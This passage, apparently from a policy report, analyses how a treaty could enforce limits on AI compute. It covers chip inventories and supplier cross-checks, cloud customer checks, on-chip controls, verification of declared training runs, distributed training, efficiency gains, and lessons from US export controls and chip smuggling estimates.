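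Scher and colleagues also consider banning all new AI chips if monitoring proves impossible. Nobody could divert new chips, but the world would lose the benefits of using them, and inspectors would still have to check that fabs made only other kinds of chips. A more drastic option is to dismantle the existing AI chips and the supply chain. A country that wanted to build superintelligence might need a decade or more to rebuild the infrastructure, which would give others time to intervene. Their draft keeps both the chips and the supply chain because they think monitoring can work.

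### Calculating how many chips are missing

With these records, inspectors could estimate how many chips had escaped them:

chips unaccounted for = chips produced − chips retired − chips located

Koopmanschap and Barten quote Epoch AI figures that fit this formula. They report 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of these to the company that owned them, and attributed 1.12 million of the rest to China and 3.36 million to other owners.

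Koopmanschap and Barten call these "chips", but the figures are H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates total sales by the end of 2025 at roughly 20 million H100-equivalents. The 15.7 million figure also matches the sum of Epoch AI's estimates for the five hyperscalers (71% of the total), the cloud company CoreWeave (852,000) and the AI developer xAI (550,000).

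Confusing H100-equivalents with physical chips could lead to a false accusation. CoreWeave's 852,000 H100-equivalents are about 520,000 physical chips, because many of them are faster than an H100. An inspector who expected one chip per H100-equivalent would wrongly report about 332,000 missing. Inspectors would have to count physical chips before converting them to H100-equivalents.

The result also depends on what counts as "located". The 20.2 million is a running total of sales, so the table counts any retired chips as still in use.

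| What counts as located | Located (million H100-equivalents) | Unaccounted for (million) |
|---|---|---|
| Chips at sites in Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centers | 3.0 | 17.2 |
| Chips that Epoch AI attributes to seven named companies | 15.7 | 4.5 |
| Those, plus chips it attributes to Chinese companies as a group | 16.8 | 3.4 |
| Chips that Koopmanschap and Barten think further tracing could cover | about 19 | about 1 |

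A treaty inspector would want the standard in the first row, which requires knowing which building the chips are in. Epoch AI's catalogue covers only large and visible sites, so a government with legal powers could do much better. The other rows are about ownership, which Epoch AI mostly inferred from sales. For Nvidia's chips, it combined the company's statements about its biggest customers with analysts' estimates and the customers' own spending. The errors can be large. For Google's TPU chips, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) gives a range of 3.1 million to 4.5 million H100-equivalents, which is wider than the Chinese total.

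Delays can also make chips appear to be missing. Epoch AI assumes that chips take one or two quarters to go from sale to operation, which means that only 12 million to 16 million of the 20 million were running at the end of 2025. An inspector who visited every working data center then would have found 4 million to 8 million fewer chips than the total, even if nobody had cheated. The total also leaves out Nvidia's unsold or undelivered stock, worth $21 billion.

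Most of the 3.36 million H100-equivalents held by "other owners" probably belong to ordinary buyers. These include dozens of smaller cloud companies, national AI projects outside the United States and firms such as Tesla, which reported 120,000. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers took between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China in 2024 and 2025, most of which would also count under "other owners".

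Koopmanschap and Barten treat the last million or so as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. At half their rated speed, a million H100s could do seven 90-day training runs of 10²⁷ FLOP at once. The formula also doesn't measure whether the chips are in one place. Under the draft treaty, a million H100s could be legal if 62,500 separate owners held 16 each.

### Checking suppliers against one another

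Inspectors can check the production figure because different companies make different parts of the same chip. Suppose each chip needs five stacks of HBM, and 5% of chips fail after packaging. If the memory makers report delivering 600,000 stacks, the packager should have assembled 120,000 chips, of which 114,000 work. If the packager reports only 100,000 working chips, 14,000 are unaccounted for.

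The packager might say it still has some of the stacks, which inspectors could count. It might also claim that 17% of its chips failed, so inspectors would need to see the failed chips too. Wafer counts are another check, but a looser one, because the number of good dies per wafer varies and chipmakers rarely publish it.

To hide the 14,000 chips, the packager would have to get the memory makers to leave about 74,000 stacks out of their reports. If it bought from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, all three would have to lie consistently, even though they compete with one another and are based in two countries.

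For most AI chips, TSMC both makes the logic dies and packages the chips, so it would supply two of the three records. Only the HBM count would come from another company. Samsung already makes both logic chips and HBM. If it also packaged its own AI chips, inspectors would have only Samsung's figures to compare.

A government that controls several companies could defeat the check in the same way. In China, Huawei designs AI chips, SMIC makes logic chips and CXMT makes DRAM. If Chinese firms could supply every part, their government could tell them all to leave out the same 14,000 chips, and their reports would match. Inspectors would need outside evidence, such as ASML's records of the lithography machines it has delivered. The number of machines in a fab limits how many wafers it can process, but this is only a loose limit on AI chips because the same machines also print other chips.

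### How many factories inspectors would have to watch

Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that fewer than 20 facilities fabricate cutting-edge AI chips. That figure may be too high, since Scher and colleagues wrote a year later that most AI chips use versions of TSMC's 5-nanometre process, which probably only two or three plants can run. Inspectors would probably have to cover more than 20 sites under Article VI, though, because they would also have to inspect HBM plants, packaging lines, test sites and server assembly factories.

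Inspectors must also be sure that no other fab is making AI chips, and some fabs that don't make them now could. Any fab with immersion DUV machines might be able to make slower ones. The draft treaty defines an advanced chip as one made on a 28-nanometre process or newer, and many fabs that make such chips have never made an AI chip. These fabs might need only occasional visits, while the few main plants would need permanent inspectors.

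Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could build a secret fab for frontier AI chips today, because it would be too large and complex. If dangerous AI came to need less computing power, a smaller and simpler fab might be enough. They expect even this fab would be easier to find than the data center using its chips.

### Whether chips are easier to count than their use

Scher and Thiergart argue that governments should track chips instead of looking for data centers, because a developer can split a training run across many sites. A run that needs 100,000 H100s could use 20 sites with 5,000 each. Even if this cost 30% more, a government determined to break a treaty could afford it. Each site would draw about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes, so it would be hard to notice from outside. A search would also turn up mostly irrelevant data centers, since computing other than AI uses more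 than 80% of the industry's electricity.

Scher and Thiergart also think it is harder to learn what a chip is doing than where it is. Inspectors need only cameras and a list to count chips. They could also measure a cluster's power consumption, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that this would reliably reveal training if a government was trying to disguise it. Rerunning a sample of the declared work would be better evidence, but both sides would have to trust the computers doing the rerun with their secrets.

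The claim is convincing for new chips, which come from a few factories, but weaker for existing ones. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that millions of chips are already in use without any central tracking, and that inspectors would struggle to find a missing one. At sites where inspectors are already present, the use of chips may be easier to control than their number. The draft treaty would require operators to switch off chips if the technical body could not verify what they were doing, whereas finding the last small clusters could take two years.

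### Chips held before the limit begins

Inspectors who began counting chips at TSMC's factories on the first day of a treaty would miss the 20 million H100-equivalents already sold. These older chips may matter less over time, because new ones could soon outnumber them. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock tripled in 2025. If that growth continued, the chips that existed at the end of 2025 would be only a ninth of the total two years later.

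Scher and colleagues reject this reply because the risk depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips. A hidden cluster of 100,000 H100s can train the same model whether the world has 20 million chips or 200 million. The reply also depends on production continuing to grow, which a strict stock limit would prevent. The tighter the limit, the longer the original chips would remain a large share of the total. Old chips eventually wear out, but perhaps not soon. Epoch AI assumes that CoreWeave will retire no chips in 2026 because customers still want the older ones.

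TSMC and the memory makers should know how many AI chips and HBM stacks they have made, so inspectors could use their records to calculate how many chips should exist when the limit takes effect. Inspectors could then work out how many chips were unaccounted for, but not where they were. They would also have to count stockpiled HBM, which a buyer could use to make finished chips later.

Governments have the most to gain from hiding chips just before the first declaration. Scher and colleagues think voluntary declarations would fail because the United States and China would each assume the other was hiding chips. They doubt that large secret state-run AI facilities exist today, but warn that governments may build them as they realize how much is at stake.

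Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if inspectors caught every new chip, governments would need to search for hidden ones only when a country joined. They do not expect that search to find everything. If an owner was actively concealing its chips, they say, inspectors could not rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

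## How a cap on training runs is enforced through clouds and chip designers

Inspectors who knew where every AI chip was would still not know whether somebody had broken a run cap. They would also need the total FLOP behind each model, which depends partly on utilization, the fraction of their rated speed that the chips achieve:

total FLOP = chips × speed × utilization × seconds

An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second on 16-bit numbers. At 40% utilization, it completes about 3.5 × 10²¹ FLOP in 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. Dividing a cap by that figure gives the number of H100s a developer needs to reach the cap in 100 days.

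| Run cap | H100s for 100 days | Chip-hours | Power | Price of the chips in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 290 | 700,000 | 0.3 megawatts | $9 million |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 2,900 | 7 million | 3 megawatts | $90 million |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 29,000 | 70 million | 29 megawatts | $900 million |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 290,000 | 700 million | 290 megawatts | $9 billion |

The assumptions matter: these counts are more than double those for 8-bit training at half the rated speed.

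Utilization is the hardest of the four numbers to check, because it depends on the developer's software. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) proposes that cloud companies use the same formula to audit their customers. Where a cloud company cannot measure utilization, the paper suggests inferring it from power draw or assuming a default. If the default were 40%, a customer running at 60% could exceed the cap by half before the audit showed it. A default of 100% would prevent this, but an honest customer running at 40% would appear to reach the cap after doing 40% of the permitted work.

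### Who owns the chips and who trains on them

Some of the largest AI developers rent almost all of their chips, so the chips' owners have records that a regulator could use. The five hyperscalers owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google alone owned about 25%. Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips or chips they rent abroad.

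Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) presents a separate data set on chip users, with estimates for five leading developers based on financial filings, analysts' figures and the developers' disclosures of power capacity.

| Developer | Compute used, December 2025 (million H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Main owners of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
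| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Meta |
| SpaceXAI, formerly xAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | itself |

The five developers' compute adds up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, well under half of the 16 million that were probably running at the time. A regulator who watched only these developers would miss most of the world's AI compute, including some that could train a large model.

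AI developers have signed with more data center owners since then. OpenAI has added Google and Amazon. Anthropic added CoreWeave in April 2026 and then agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data center, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year, according to Epoch AI. Colossus 1 alone could complete a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in roughly 100 days. At the highest proposed caps, one cloud company might therefore have records of an entire illegal run. At lower caps, a customer could divide an illegal run among several companies, none of which would see the total.

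### Customer checks by cloud providers

Banks must find out who their customers are before moving large sums for them, and several researchers want similar "know your customer" rules for cloud companies. Before renting out many chips, a cloud company would learn who the customer is, who owns it and what the chips are for. It would then track the customer's usage, report FLOP per customer to the regulator, and refuse service to anyone over the limit. Al Ramiah and colleagues add that clouds should turn away unverified customers above a set amount of compute and that regulators should inspect the clouds' records and system settings.

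Avellar and Grunewald designed the accounting for US export controls, but it would work the same way for a run cap. The cloud provider collects its logs of which chips it allocated to whom, its bills, and any measurements of utilization or power. It applies the formula to each job, adds up the jobs for each customer, and compares the result with the chip-hours it billed. Twice a year, it sends the totals to the government or an accredited auditor.

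Two reports a year would be too slow to stop a run that takes 100 days. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) summarises a faster method from Egan and Heim, who proposed customer checks for AI compute in 2023. Clouds would keep a running count of each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning at set fractions of the threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. For a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP, a warning at half the threshold would come after 3.5 million chip-hours, on day 50 of a 100-day run on 2,900 H100s.

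A customer's total compute use on a cloud is an upper bound on its largest training run there, so a small company whose total is under the cap cannot have broken it on that cloud. For the biggest developers, the total is almost no help. At 40% utilization, OpenAI's 1.74 million H100-equivalents would pass 10²⁷ FLOP in about 17 days even if every job were small, and roughly half of its compute in 2025 went to serving users. To tell whether such a developer had broken the cap, the cloud would need to know what each job was.

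Software can help identify AI training to some extent. According to Ansari, classifiers have done so with 95% accuracy across ten model architectures, using measurements such as power draw and network traffic. The classifiers become less accurate when training is split across several providers, and nobody has systematically tested them against customers who disguise their work.

Cloud providers already collect much of the data a regulator would need, for billing and catching fraud. *Beyond Training* (2026) cites Amazon's Bedrock service, which links requests to customer accounts and can log them, though its identity checks fall short of full regulatory ones. Bedrock's customers mostly use finished models, so a regulator would need similar records for customers who rent chips, and would have to require providers to keep them for longer than a training run lasts. For comparison, OpenAI keeps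 its abuse-detection logs for 30 days by default.

*Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) notes the objection that customer checks could conflict with privacy law. This objection is stronger against inspecting what customers do than against counting their chip-hours, which clouds must do anyway for billing.

Few clouds are legally required to do any of this to enforce a cap on training runs. Avellar and Grunewald write that, as of July 2026, US export rules did not directly regulate access to chips through the cloud, although the government could attach conditions to chip export licences and Congress was considering a bill to extend its powers. President Biden's rescinded 2023 order told US clouds to verify foreign customers and report when those customers trained large models. The EU requires developers to notify the European Commission within two weeks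 of reaching 10²⁵ FLOP or expecting to reach it, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*.

Customer checks also depend on the cloud and the customer being different companies. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI accounted for about half of the compute in the table above, and they mostly used chips owned by their own corporate groups, so they would be reporting on themselves.

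### Controls built into chips

A chip could also enforce the cap on its own. In the usual design, a regulator issues a licence for a fixed amount of computation, in the form of a file signed with a secret key. The chip counts its work against the licence and, when the allowance runs out, slows down or stops until it gets a new licence. One version that Ansari describes would cut an unlicensed chip to 1% of its normal performance. The regulator would not need the cloud's cooperation, but would need every chip designer to include the control and every fab to make it as designed.

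Of the three designs for on-chip controls that Ansari compares, the cheapest reuses the H100's existing counters for operations, memory accesses and network traffic. Engineers designed these counters for finding faults, and software can access them, so Ansari considers this design the weakest against a determined cheat. Another design places about 10,000 tiny security blocks across the chip, each able to shut off an essential function. With fewer than 40,000 transistors per block, they would use about half a percent of an H100's 80 billion transistors. Ansari doubts that blocks this small could resist attacks that read secrets from a chip's power use.

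The third design puts a "guarantee processor" beside the AI chip, inside an enclosure that wipes its secrets if anyone breaks in. All instructions and data going to or from the AI chip pass through this processor, so it is a single point of failure. Nobody has published figures on how much it would slow the chip down.

A run cap needs something like the third design, because a count of one chip's operations cannot show the size of a run. An H100 does the same 3.5 × 10²¹ FLOP in 100 days whether it trains a small model alone or is one of 290 chips training a single model. The control must also record which chips exchanged data, so that it can add up their work without double counting.

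These on-chip controls are not ready. Ansari says on-chip metering still needs research, and cites an estimate that leading chip companies would take 18 months to four years to develop it, with another four years before enough of the new chips were in use. If the work had started at the end of 2026, the controls would be widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Scher and Thiergart were more hopeful in 2024. They thought engineers could design and test one version of the guarantee processor in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. Fitting it would be a large job because inspectors would first have to find the chips.

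Governments could also break the controls. Ansari expects that a government laboratory could defeat the protection on a single chip, but not on thousands one by one. A flaw inserted during design, manufacture or packaging is a more serious risk because it would affect every chip in a production run. A treaty partner would therefore have to trust both Nvidia's design and TSMC's manufacturing, or check samples of the finished chips.

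Google would be the hardest for an inspector to check of the designers that would have to install these controls. Its TPU chips make up about a fifth of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI. Google designs and owns them, rents some to other companies and trains its own models on them, so it would supply most of the evidence at every stage.

Countries that import chips also have reason to resist a switch that would let a foreign government turn those chips off. Some proposals would require several governments to agree before a chip shuts down, but nobody has worked out the details.

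### Checking runs that developers declare

Inspectors could also ask developers to declare their training runs and then check the declarations. The developer would hand over the code and data that Scher and colleagues' draft treaty requires, along with copies of the model saved at intervals during training. Inspectors would choose some intervals at random, repeat the training from the copy saved at the start of each, and see whether they get the copy saved at the end. If they do, they can credit the developer with the chip-hours that the declared work should have taken.

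Inspectors would have to repeat only a small part of a training run to check it. If a developer divided a run into 1,000 intervals and faked 10% of them, repeating 30 random intervals would give inspectors about a 96% chance of finding at least one fake, using 3% of the run's compute. Finding computers that both sides trust with the work would be harder, and Scher and Thiergart call it "a tall order".

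Repeating a declared run shows that it happened, but the developer could have trained something else on the same chips at other times. Inspectors therefore have to account for the remaining chip-hours, and a lower cap requires them to account for more. A site with 10,000 H100s has 24 million chip-hours in 100 days. Three percent of that is 720,000 chip-hours, slightly more than a run of 10²⁴ FLOP requires, so inspectors enforcing a 10²⁴ FLOP cap would have to explain more than 97% of the site's chip-hours. Under a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP, they would not have to explain any, because the whole site could perform only about 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in that time.

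Even good records leave big gaps at large companies, because the same percentage error covers more compute as a company grows, while the cap stays the same. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that AI companies log every workload with its chip-hours, user, model and data, and open the log to auditors, to verify how they divide their compute. Dean and Larsen argue that with extra safeguards auditors could keep the error to about 6% even if companies tried to cheat. If 6% of OpenAI's chips at the end of 2025 had escaped such an audit, they could have done a run of about 3.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days.

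Auditors can also calculate a run's size in two ways and compare the results. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, describes one method based on hardware, which uses the formula above, and one based on the model's structure. For a simple language model, a common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) per token (a piece of text) in training. By that rule, a model with 100 billion parameters that trained on 15 trillion tokens would have taken about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If the chip records showed twice as much, the developer would have to explain what else the chips had been doing. The Commission accepts either method, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*.

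Inspection needs less new technology than the other methods, and Ansari thinks governments could start immediately, though inspectors' time would limit how many sites they could cover. Inspectors would depend mainly on the developer and the site's operator to let them in. Anthropic has voluntarily offered some access. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes figures on how it divides its compute, and the company says it will embed outside evaluators with access similar to that of its internal risk teams. A company could withdraw such an offer, so enforcing a cap on training runs would require a legal right of entry.

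### New clouds and new chipmakers

Customer checks get harder as more companies rent out chips. CoreWeave and other specialist AI clouds compete with the hyperscalers, and SpaceX began renting capacity to Anthropic and Google in 2026. Governments are also sponsoring data centers. Avellar and Grunewald report that the Abu Dhabi technology group G42 is developing a system to show how customers use computing power in countries in the Pax Silica supply-chain partnership. The European Union plans "AI gigafactories", large computing centers with public funding, partly so that European companies depend less on American clouds.

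The five hyperscalers' share of AI compute has grown despite these newcomers, but the amount of compute outside the five has grown too. At the end of 2025 it came to about 5.8 million H100-equivalents, or 29% of the 20 million worldwide. In early 2024 it was probably less than 2.6 million, because the whole world had fewer than 7 million. This outside compute could now support 20 training runs of 10²⁷ FLOP at once, but only if its many owners worked together.

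Most of these new owners buy chips from the same few designers, who depend on TSMC and the three memory makers. If a gigafactory filled with Nvidia chips opened in Europe, inspectors could still learn about the chips from production records, and the chips would still have any controls Nvidia had built in. The regulator would have to oversee one more company and perhaps persuade one more government.

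A new chip supplier weakens enforcement more than even a hundred new clouds renting out Nvidia chips would. In 2025, after exports of Nvidia's H20 chip paused, Huawei overtook Nvidia as the largest supplier of AI computing power in China, measured by rated speed, according to Epoch AI. Nvidia cannot install controls on Huawei's chips or report who bought them. A regulator would need Huawei to do both, which in practice means needing the Chinese government's cooperation. The problem is limited for now because Chinese companies have a small share of the world's compute, but a second supplier on Nvidia's scale would make it much worse.

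### Why a run cap needs an inventory of chips

All three methods work only on declared chips. Cloud reports leave out chips whose owners the regulator does not know about, older chips have no built-in controls, and inspectors cannot request records from sites they do not know exist. Scher and Thiergart therefore begin their plan for verifying a run cap by locating AI chips. Inspectors would then rule out sites too small for a large run and check the rest. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) similarly combines a ban on large runs with tracking of chip production and a requirement to move all larger clusters into monitored data centers.

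A run cap therefore needs much of the same machinery as a stock limit, including records from TSMC and the memory makers and a registry of chips. The lower the cap, the more precise the inventory has to be. Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors could miss hidden sites. At 40% utilization, 10,000 H100s at such sites would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in three days and 10²⁶ in about 290 days, but would take almost eight years to reach 10²⁷. With 100,000 H100s, a developer could reach 10²⁷ in 290 days.

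A regulator could enforce a cap of 10²⁷ operations even if its chip inventory missed many small clusters. Under a cap of 10²⁴, any 290 missing chips could be enough to break the cap, so the regulator would need almost as complete a count as it would to enforce a strict limit on chip stocks. Enforcing a lower cap therefore depends more on the firms that make chips.

Checking where chips are could help enforce a cap. A trusted server sends a chip a challenge that only that chip can answer, then times the reply. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost under $1 million over several years. Nvidia has developed opt-in software for such checks. Avellar and Grunewald point out that the checks reveal little while chips are in transit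 or in a warehouse. A regulator also needs the designer's help to set up the system, and a copied secret key would defeat it, as it would the registry.

### Splitting a run across clouds and distant sites

A developer can also hide a run by splitting it into parts that each look small. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, call this "compute structuring", after the way criminals split cash deposits to stay below a bank's reporting limit. If clouds had to report any customer who used 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer who wanted a run of 10²⁵ FLOP could open accounts with 12 clouds and use about 8 × 10²³ FLOP on each. Each cloud would see a customer renting roughly 240 H100s for 100 days. Ansari cites an analysis by the think tank RAND, which found that a developer could, in theory, have hidden the 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP used to train BLOOM, an open model from 2022, as 58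 jobs of 10²² FLOP.

Clouds could catch this if they pooled their records. Avellar and Grunewald suggest copying an arrangement that lets US financial institutions share signs of fraud. The cloud version would have to include every cloud that rents out enough chips to matter, and the customer checks would have to be good enough to show that 12 shell companies had the same owner. In 2025 Kryś and colleagues thought work on customer checks and monitoring was moving too slowly to deal with the risk.

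Until recently the chips in a large run had to be close together, which made it harder to evade a cap by splitting the run across distant sites. In the standard method, each group of chips trains its own copy of the model on part of the data, and the groups then merge the results. Merging after every step requires very fast links. Newer methods let each group work alone for longer, which often cuts communication by a factor of up to 500. INTELLECT-1 was trained over the internet on volunteers' and companies' chips on several continents, and the groups merged their copies once every 38 minutes. Kryś and colleagues expect that a developer could make the gaps between merges longer or irregular to hide the pattern.

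They distinguish two kinds of training over long distances. In distributed training, one company coordinates several sites that it owns or rents. Google did this for Gemini 1.5 and OpenAI for GPT-4.5, partly because it is hard to get enough power in one place. Inspectors therefore cannot treat training at several sites as suspicious in itself. In decentralised training, many participants contribute chips and nobody is in overall charge. No fully decentralised system existed when they wrote, and the models that came closest had about 10 billion parameters and did worse on tests than others of similar size. If such a system worked well, a regulator would have no company to fine or account to close.

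Long-distance training does not reduce the total FLOP that a model needs. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP still takes 290,000 H100s for 100 days, and probably more because of lost efficiency. Few groups could gather that many chips without a cloud or chipmaker noticing. Long-distance training is a much greater threat to a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty. The treaty leaves 16-chip clusters unmonitored, and 19 of them, linked slowly enough not to count as one, could together reach the cap in about 100 days if they lost no efficiency.

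Barnett suggests several responses, including limiting the total memory of unmonitored clusters, reducing the permitted cluster size, and asking internet providers to look for unusual traffic, though Barnett acknowledges that a skilled developer could disguise the traffic. Reducing the permitted cluster size would push enforcement back towards counting individual chips.

### More capability from fewer FLOP

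If training methods improve enough, a developer can comply with a run cap and still train a model as capable as those the cap was meant to prevent. Barnett collects estimates that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A level that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to reach today would take 10²⁵ in about two years at the lower rate, or in less than seven months at the higher rate. The estimates vary so much that a regulator could not use them to set a timetable for lowering the cap.

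Anthropic's recent disclosures suggest that a cap at 10²⁶ FLOP would miss many models. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Some of them had advanced the frontier. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that a threshold of 10²⁶ alone could miss capable models and that the company had been recommending since June that regulation of large developers' models begin at 10²⁵, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

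In *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) took this as bad news for any agreement that relies on verifying compute, because unmonitored clusters might already be large enough to be dangerous. Another user, Vladimir_Nesov, replied that "most" models need not include the strongest. Nesov guessed that Claude Fable 5.0 took about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and that matching it with the better methods of 2026 would still take about 10²⁶. The company keeps the real figures secret, but Nesov is right that the disclosure does not show how much compute the most capable models need.

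Davidson (2026) points out in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many new training methods help large runs much more than small ones, which is another reason a low cap might hold up better than the yearly rates suggest. In Davidson's invented example, a method makes a run of 10²⁰ FLOP 1.1 times more efficient and a run of 10²⁵ FLOP four times more efficient. If real methods behave like this, a developer held to 10²⁴ FLOP would get only part of the benefit of advances that companies made with much larger runs.

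A run cap also does not cover the computation a model uses after training. Recent models can improve their answers by working on a question for longer, and that computation does not count towards the total. Erben and colleagues say that this and other changes have weakened the link between training compute and ability. They recommend using a threshold to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models for closer examination, rather than as a fixed measure of what a model can do. They also propose reviewing the threshold regularly. Regulators could do this more easily for a reporting threshold than for a ban written into a treaty.

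Some developers are considering limits on training results instead of compute. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI companies agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan (2026) responded in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* with Anthropic's own figures and a list of drawbacks. Loss would reflect gains from more efficient methods, which a FLOP count misses, but not gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn skills such as coding. Clouds and chipmakers also couldn't help enforce a limit on loss, because only the developer can measure it unless inspectors are allowed to test the model.

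If governments keep measuring training runs in FLOP, they can respond to better training methods by lowering the cap, but each tenfold cut requires them to monitor clusters a tenth of the size. Lowering the cap from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ FLOP would cut the price of the smallest cluster that could break it in 100 days from about $900 million to $90 million. Barnett expects that limits on compute would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics card could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

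## What export controls show about limits enforced through a few firms

No government has yet enforced a stock limit or a run cap. The closest real-world test of limiting AI compute through a few firms is the US effort to keep advanced AI chips out of China, which began in October 2022. US rules now restrict Nvidia's best chips, HBM and many chipmaking machines, so enforcing them involves most of the companies that a treaty would rely on.

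Unlike a treaty, the controls do not require other countries' consent, and they deny chips to some buyers without limiting the total. An American company may buy as many chips as it can afford, and Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States. Chinese companies have a reason to smuggle chips because they cannot legally import the ones they want, and the Chinese government has no duty to stop smugglers. A treaty that bound both countries would give it that duty, but would also give American companies a reason to hide chips.

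The United States has also had to act largely through other countries' companies. Its main tool is the foreign direct product rule, which claims authority over goods made abroad with American technology. According to *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, allies such as the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea control important chokepoints but have no equivalent rule. Their export laws grew out of agreements against the spread of weapons. Adding an item to the control list of one such agreement, the Wassenaar Arrangement, can take three years and needs the consent of every member, including Russia. The Dutch and Japanese governments still used their own laws to restrict sales of chipmaking machines in 2023.

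### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration came closest to writing a stock limit into law with its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) explains that the rule divided the world into three groups. Close allies could buy chips almost freely, while countries under US arms embargoes, such as China and Russia, remained cut off. Most other countries could each import up to 50,000 H100-equivalents from 2025 to 2027, or twice as many if their government signed an agreement with the United States. At 40% utilization, 50,000 H100s would perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about two months and 10²⁷ in 19 months.

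Cloud companies could exceed the quota if the US government certified them as trusted. The law firm Steptoe lists the conditions for companies from the allied group:

- They had to keep at least 75% of their AI computing power in allied countries.
- They could place no more than 25% in the middle group as a whole.
- They could place no more than 7% in any one middle-group country.

American companies also had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States. Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so with trusted status it could have placed 350,000 in a single middle-group country, seven times that country's quota. The conditions limited shares rather than amounts, so Google could have doubled that number by doubling its total stock.

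The US government would have depended on the hyperscalers to meet security standards and report on their chips, in return for access to markets where other companies faced a quota. Officials would have needed to check only a few large companies instead of thousands of buyers.

Small orders were the weak point. Any company in a middle-group country could buy about 1,700 H100-equivalents a year without a licence, and these did not count towards its country's quota. Thirty companies could have bought 51,000, more than the quota. Carnegie warned that a single buyer could set up several shell companies, and suggested lowering the allowance to about 300. A company with 1,700 H100s could reach the cap in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty in about 17 days.

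The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, days before it was due to apply, and promised something "much simpler". Steptoe reports that critics thought the rule was too complex and would push middle-group countries towards Chinese suppliers. Poland and Israel resented being in the middle group. Critics also said the rule would undermine American hyperscalers and chip designers, which were planning large investments abroad. The companies that would have enforced the quota therefore stood to lose sales from it. No hyperscaler had to report under the rule, so it provides no evidence of how complete or honest the reports would have been.

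### How many chips smugglers have moved

In the most detailed public estimate of chip smuggling, *Diversion and resale* (2026), Epoch AI concluded that smugglers had taken about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The 660,000 figure is about 3% of the world's AI compute and a third of the AI compute inside China.

Epoch AI reached this figure in two ways. First, it added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say went missing from legal supply chains, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. It reduced that number to allow for false or exaggerated claims, then raised it, assuming that investigators detect only about a quarter of smuggling. This gave about 530,000. Second, it estimated sales inside China by multiplying the number of sellers by the number of chips each one sold in a year. For 2024 it assumed 38 to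 150 sellers and about 200 to 12,000 chips per seller. This gave about 700,000.

The two results are close, but they rely on several of the same cases. The detection rate matters most. Epoch AI borrowed it partly from research on tax evasion and corporate fraud, and says the evidence cannot settle whether the true rate is nearer 10% or 80%.

| Estimate | Period | Middle estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
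| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 159,000 H100-equivalents | 64,000 to 419,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | 480,000 H100-equivalents | 189,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | 2024 and 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The first row comes from CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank whose method Epoch AI adapted. Epoch AI's yearly figure tripled between 2024 and 2025, partly because smugglers switched to faster chips. New US restrictions in April 2025 also gave buyers more reason to use the black market.

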